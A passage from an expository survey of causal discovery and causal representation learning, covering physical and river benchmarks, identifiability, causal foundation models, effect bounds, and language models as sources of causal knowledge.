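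*Mapping and Advancing the Scalability-Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) reports more recent results for 23 variables and 10,000 examples from a causal chamber. The table gives the share of linked pairs that each method found and the share of true arrows that it found with the right direction. The last column gives the share of its reported arrows that were correct.

| Method | Linked pairs found | Arrows found | Reported arrows that were correct |
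|---|---|---|---|
| Spade-Hist | 46% | 45% | 58% |
| CauScale (pretrained) | 41% | 30% | 25% |
| TOPIC | 55% | 22% | 16% |
| CAM | 80% | 20% | 5% |

Spade-Hist correctly oriented almost every link it found but missed more than half of the links. TOPIC and CAM found more links but oriented most of them the wrong way, which is worse than choosing directions at random. Methods can do better on smaller problems. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Additive Models with Optimization and Statistical Guarantees* (2025) reports strong results on eight variables from the light tunnel, where only one of the effects was nonlinear.

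The chambers also provide a physical test of causal predictors. Gamella and colleagues used linear regression to predict a light sensor's reading. The model that used only the direct causes, the settings of the light source, had the most stable error when the researchers changed other parts of the machine. Models with extra inputs were more accurate at first but did worse once those inputs were disturbed. This agrees with the theory, but the researchers already knew the causes.

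*CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) uses rivers, a natural system whose graph is also known because water flows downstream. Its data record the flow every 15 minutes for five years at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. In most of the tests, methods had to find the links among three or five stations. For groups of five, the table gives the probability that a method ranks a real link above a false one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

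| Method | All connected groups | Stations in a single chain | Common cause hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction from past values | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| VarLiNGAM | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| PCMCI | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Assume smaller rivers flow into larger ones | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Assume each river flows into the next larger one | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

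VarLiNGAM and DYNOTEARS are versions of LiNGAM and NOTEARS for time series. The most reliable method was one of the simplest. It links one station to another if the first station's past flow helps predict the second's. Comparing the average size of the rivers matched or beat several discovery methods. Stein and colleagues reported results for each method's best settings, which nobody could identify without knowing the true graph, so the scores are somewhat generous.

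Rivers violate several common assumptions. Rain can fall on many stations at once, which makes it a hidden common cause, and water travels faster between stations when the river is high. Stein and colleagues got better results by further training a pretrained network on groups of Bavarian stations with known graphs. Its scores improved on every set of groups from eastern Germany, and it beat the best other method on half of the sets.

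## Learning the variables themselves, and supplying structure from outside

The methods in the previous section all start from a table whose columns are already the right variables. A photograph has no such columns, and switching on a lamp may change every pixel.

Causal representation learning is the task of finding the variables as well as the links between them. Schölkopf and colleagues write an observation X, such as an image, as

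X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

where S₁ to Sₙ are causal variables that nobody has recorded and G is an unknown nonlinear function. There are far fewer variables than pixels. The learner sees only X and has to recover the variables, or at least those that matter for the task, along with their causal graph. Even the right level of detail is open, since a cup can count as one object or as a handle and a body.

### Why passive data do not single out the variables

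Suppose that images of a table depend on the position of a cup, C, and the position of a knife, K. Both are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. Now define two other variables:

A = (C + K)/√2 and B = (C − K)/√2

These also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (Var C − Var K)/2 = 0, and since they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. A and B determine C and K, and therefore the image, so a model built on A and B can produce exactly the same images, with the same frequencies, as one built on C and K.

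Every other rotation of C and K works equally well. The joint density is proportional to exp(−(c² + k²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation leaves that distance unchanged.

The two models differ when they are used to guide actions. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to slide a cup while a nearby knife stays still. If the robot raised A by 1 and held B fixed, the cup and the knife would both move by 0.71. Measuring accuracy on passive images would not reveal this problem.

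Non-Gaussian variables are easier to separate if the mixing is linear. If C and K were uniform, their possible values would fill a square, which a 45-degree rotation would turn into a diamond. An extreme value of A would then force B to be near zero, so A and B would be dependent and the learner could reject them. Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on this idea.

But images are not linear mixtures, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is not enough when the mixing can be nonlinear. They found a way to construct, from any two variables, a new one independent of the first, as *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains. With height and weight, for example, the new variable could be a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. Height and this percentile are independent, and together they determine both measurements. The same is true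 of weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight, so independence gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved similarly that a method cannot learn to give each factor in the data its own variable without labels unless it makes assumptions about both the models and the data. They trained more than 12,000 models and found no way to pick out the good ones without supervision. Better-separated factors also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks, one of the hoped-for benefits.

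Many such methods look for independent factors, but causal variables often depend on one another. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that forks and knives tend to appear together, although a person can move either one alone.

### What restores identifiability

To rule out A and B, the learner needs evidence that changes when variables are mixed, which interventions can supply. Suppose a second set of images is taken after somebody moves the cup 3 units to the right. Of C and K, only C has a different mean, whereas the means of A and B both change by 2.1. A learner that looks for variables in which each intervention changes a single mechanism would choose C and K.

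In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can identify the causal variables from pairs of observations taken before and after random interventions, without knowing what the interventions were. Naturally occurring pairs can also help. *Causal Foundation Models* uses simulated astronomical data in which the same star is measured under different conditions and different stars are measured under the same conditions. This lets a network separate the star's signal from the instrument's effects, just as one would like to separate signs of disease from the effects of the scanner.

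Changes over time can also help a network learn the hidden variables. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse a method that trains a network to give successive video frames similar representations while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian. Suppose each hidden variable is Gaussian and has a correlation of ρ with its own value in the next frame. A learned feature that is linear in the hidden variables also has a correlation of ρ between frames, but a quadratic feature has only ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. If ρ = 0.9, a feature whose variance is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. Training therefore favours linear features, and the best possible representation is a rotation of the true variables.

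That still leaves A and B as good as C and K. The choice between the pairs matters for the robot that has to move only the cup, but not for some other purposes. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with the rotated variables gives the same actions if the cost of a plan depends only on distances.

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues remove the rotation by looking at which parts of the image each variable affects. Suppose the cup affects pixels 1 to 3 and the knife affects pixels 3 to 5, making six dependences. The rotated variables A and B each affect all five pixels, making ten. Their method chooses the rotation with the fewest dependences. It can even separate the cup from the lighting, because the lighting affects every pixel and the cup affects only some. It fails if two variables affect exactly the same pixels.

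The table summarises what each kind of evidence can identify, given unlimited data and the assumptions of the relevant theorem.

| Evidence | What the learner can recover | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on every variable | The variables and their graph | Order and scale of the variables |
| Pairs from before and after an intervention | The variables and their graph | Order, and the scale of each variable, which may be distorted |
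| Several views, such as a camera and a sensor | The group of variables that the views share | Any reversible mixing within the group |
| Successive frames with Gaussian variables | All the variables together | A rotation |
| The same, with each variable affecting different pixels | Each variable separately | Order and sign |

### How far this works on real data

Researchers score these methods with two main measures. R² is high if some combination of the learned variables predicts the true ones. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches each learned variable with one true variable and averages the correlations. For A and B, R² is 1 but the MCC is only 0.71. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) reports a more extreme case, a method with an R² of 0.92 and an MCC of 0.36. The network had kept the information about the true variables but mixed those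 variables together.

A high MCC can also mislead. If the positions of the cup and the knife had a correlation of 0.9, a network that learned the cup's position twice and ignored the knife would score 0.95. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found false positives of this general kind as high as 0.97, and that every measure it examined fails in at least one common setting.

Both scores require knowing the true variables, so most tests use simulations. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) recovered the exact graph of four hidden variables from 10,000 generated images of balls. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides more realistic simulated scenes. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues also used only simulated or rendered data and had not yet tried their method on a physical robot.

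A test on real images had discouraging results. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used the light tunnel described earlier. Five settings determine each photograph: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of two polarisers. The researchers tested one method from each of three families:

- **Interventions.** The method received 60,000 images, including 10,000 for an intervention on each setting. Its MCC was 0.285 on real images and 0.891 on images from a simulator of the same tunnel. On the real images, it also produced very different graphs each time it ran.
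- **Several views.** The method recovered the light settings by combining the photographs with light-sensor readings. It did not recover the polariser angles, even when one of the views was an almost direct measurement of the angle.
- **Time series.** The method failed on both the real and the simulated images.

An ordinary network trained with labels could recover all five settings from the photographs, so the photographs did contain the information. The main difference between the real and simulated images was noise, which probably explains why the first method failed but not why the other two did. The researchers had made the five settings depend on one another in ways that suited each method, so real applications could be harder still.

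Passive data can be a problem even in simulation. Klindt and colleagues trained their method on images of a simulated two-jointed arm. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, the method recovered them with an R² of up to 0.95. When the images came from an arm carrying out a task, the overall R² never exceeded 0.5. An agent pursuing a goal visits only some positions and moves its joints in a coordinated way, which violates several of the theorem's assumptions.

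In biology, researchers can perform real interventions by disturbing genes in single cells. But most of the theory assumes an intervention on every hidden variable, and *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) notes that real experiments rarely meet this condition. A method may still make useful predictions without meeting it. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports better predictions for unseen disturbances on real data, although its method's assumptions hold only approximately. Nobody knows the true hidden variables of a cell, so this result cannot show that the method found them.

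### Graphs from experts

When the variables are known, a person can supply the graph instead of leaving a program to infer it. *FADO* (2026) gives an example from the light tunnel, where one infrared sensor has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.90 with it, because both respond to the tunnel's settings. TreeSHAP, a popular method for explaining predictions, ranked this sensor as the most important input. Adjustment based on the tunnel's published graph correctly estimated its effect as close to zero. TreeSHAP's ranking may be a fair account of what the predictive model used, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to change the outcome.

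Few systems have a published graph. More often, an expert knows a few of the causal relations, can rule out others and is unsure about the rest.

### Causal foundation models

A causal foundation model is a network that learns to estimate causal effects by practising on simulated systems. Its training repeats three steps:

1. A program draws a random structural causal model and generates a table of passive data from it.
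2. The program intervenes on one variable in the same model and records the outcome.
3. The network receives the table and a description of the intervention, and learns to predict the outcome.

Once trained, the network can predict the effect of an intervention from a real table without further training. If several graphs fit the table, it averages over them.

*Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) shows the drawback with a treatment T and an outcome Y equal to 0.25T plus Gaussian noise. The data fit both causal directions, and a network with no other information gave them equal weight. Setting T to 2 gives an expected outcome of 0.5 if T causes Y and 0 if Y causes T. The network's average prediction would be 0.25, which is wrong either way. When the researchers told the network the direction, it predicted the correct effect.

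Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, warn that without such assumptions a network may never converge to the true effect, however much data it receives. They train a separate network for each set of assumptions. Reuter and colleagues instead train one network that accepts assumptions as an input. For each pair of variables, the user enters 1 if the first causes the second, −1 if it does not, and 0 if the answer is unknown. Indirect causes count, so the user can enter 1 for smoking and cancer without knowing every biological step between them. Some entries follow from the order of events, because a later measurement cannot cause an earlier one.

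They tested the network on four partly simulated data sets with no hidden confounders. The table gives the relative error in the estimated average effect. A model that always predicted no effect would score 1.

| Data set | Ordinary predictive network | Causal network, no causal information | Causal network, partial information |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| ACIC | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
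| CPS | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| PSID | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.09 |

Partial information clearly helped on the first three datasets. Without it, the causal network did worse than the ordinary one on ACIC and CPS, presumably because it gave weight to graphs that an expert would have ruled out. On PSID, where the numbers of treated and untreated people were very unequal, all three networks did about as badly as predicting no effect. The information helped there too once the researchers balanced the groups. But the errors were still large, and the information was correct by design.

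Training on simulated systems can carry over to real ones. Qiao and colleagues report strong results for their causal discovery network on light-tunnel data and on 95 real cause-effect pairs.

Pretraining models to forecast time series does not have the same benefit. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) tested pretrained forecasting models on the wind tunnel described earlier, where raising the load on one fan by one unit changes the air pressure by 16.4 units. The models' forecasts changed by only 0.2 to 0.5 times that amount. Their response was about the same whether or not a second fan had been moving in step with the first, so they were underreacting to the first fan rather than correcting for the second.

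### When an effect can only be bounded

With a hidden confounder, the data and the graph may still leave a range of possible effects. In the earlier survey of weight and heart disease, three of every 18 people were overweight, and one of those three had heart disease. If everybody were overweight, we don't know how many of the other 15 would have heart disease. It could be none of them or all of them, so the overall rate would be between 1/18 and 16/18, or about 6% to 89%.

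Both models that fitted the survey fall in this range, at 1/6 and 1/3. The range narrows if we also assume that being overweight never prevents heart disease. The two people who have heart disease without being overweight would then still have it, so the rate is at least 3/18, or about 17%.

*Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* trains networks to estimate such bounds from data, with optional assumptions about the structure. A wide range is less convenient than a single number, but it shows a doctor or an official that the data do not settle the question.

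### Language models as a source of causal knowledge

A language model could supply a graph when no expert is available, because its training text includes reports of other people's experiments.

Passive training can also teach a program how to experiment. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate an expert who first intervened on a system to find its causal links and then used those links to reach a goal. In tests, the agents could run their own experiments to discover and use causal links that had never occurred in the training data. A language model could also learn such strategies from a few examples, if the examples included explanations. However, the agents had learned from recordings of an expert's experiments, and most passive data are not recordings of experiments.

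Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models that answer causal questions correctly are repeating causal facts from their training text. For example, a model may have learned that altitude affects temperature by training on sentences that say so, without being able to work it out from measurements.

Even if this is right, reciting facts may be good enough for someone who needs a graph of well-studied variables. But recitation can repeat mistakes. For example, text written before the large trials of hormone replacement therapy would support the belief that it protects the heart.

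Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested causal reasoning without familiar facts in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* Each question listed which of several abstract variables were correlated or independent, then asked whether a particular causal relation followed. The 17 models did little better than chance. GPT-4's F1 score, which penalizes both missed relations and false alarms, was 29%, compared with about 20% for random guessing. Further training raised scores sharply, but they fell when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

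These scores are poor evidence about current models, which are far better at long deductions and can write and run a program for the task. The PC algorithm answers questions of this kind mechanically. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can choose between Markov-equivalent graphs, because the correlations do not determine which graph is correct.

Practical causal analysis also requires judgement about how the data arose. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 questions about 139 real data sets, mostly from published research. For each question, a system must name the treatment, the outcome, the control variables and the research design, then estimate the effect. The benchmark scores the design separately from the estimate, so a system can't get full credit for reaching a plausible number by an invalid method.

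### When the supplied structure is wrong

A wrong graph can produce a precise but wrong answer. In the earlier toxin example, each extra unit of exposure makes the illness one unit more severe, and the illness affects a blood test. An analyst with the correct graph would leave out the blood test and estimate an effect of 1. Suppose the supplied graph shows the blood test as a common cause of exposure and illness. The analyst would then control for it and estimate an effect of 0.2, the weight on exposure in the regression that uses both inputs. More data would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 1.

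Training that enforces the wrong form of invariance can also damage a learned representation. Behnam and Wang describe a case where the inputs cause the target but the method assumes the reverse, so the network has to discard the information that predicts the target.

Data can expose some errors in a causal graph, such as showing two variables as unconnected when they are correlated. But the wrong graph in the toxin example links all three pairs of variables, so it implies no independences and fits any data on them. The order of events would be enough to reject it, because a blood test taken after the exposure cannot have caused the exposure.

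Leaving a doubtful relation blank is usually safer than guessing, because a wrong guess can rule out the correct graph. A blank entry gives up a possible improvement, but it seems to do little other harm. When Reuter and colleagues hid all causal information from their network, its average error was about the same as that of a network trained without any.
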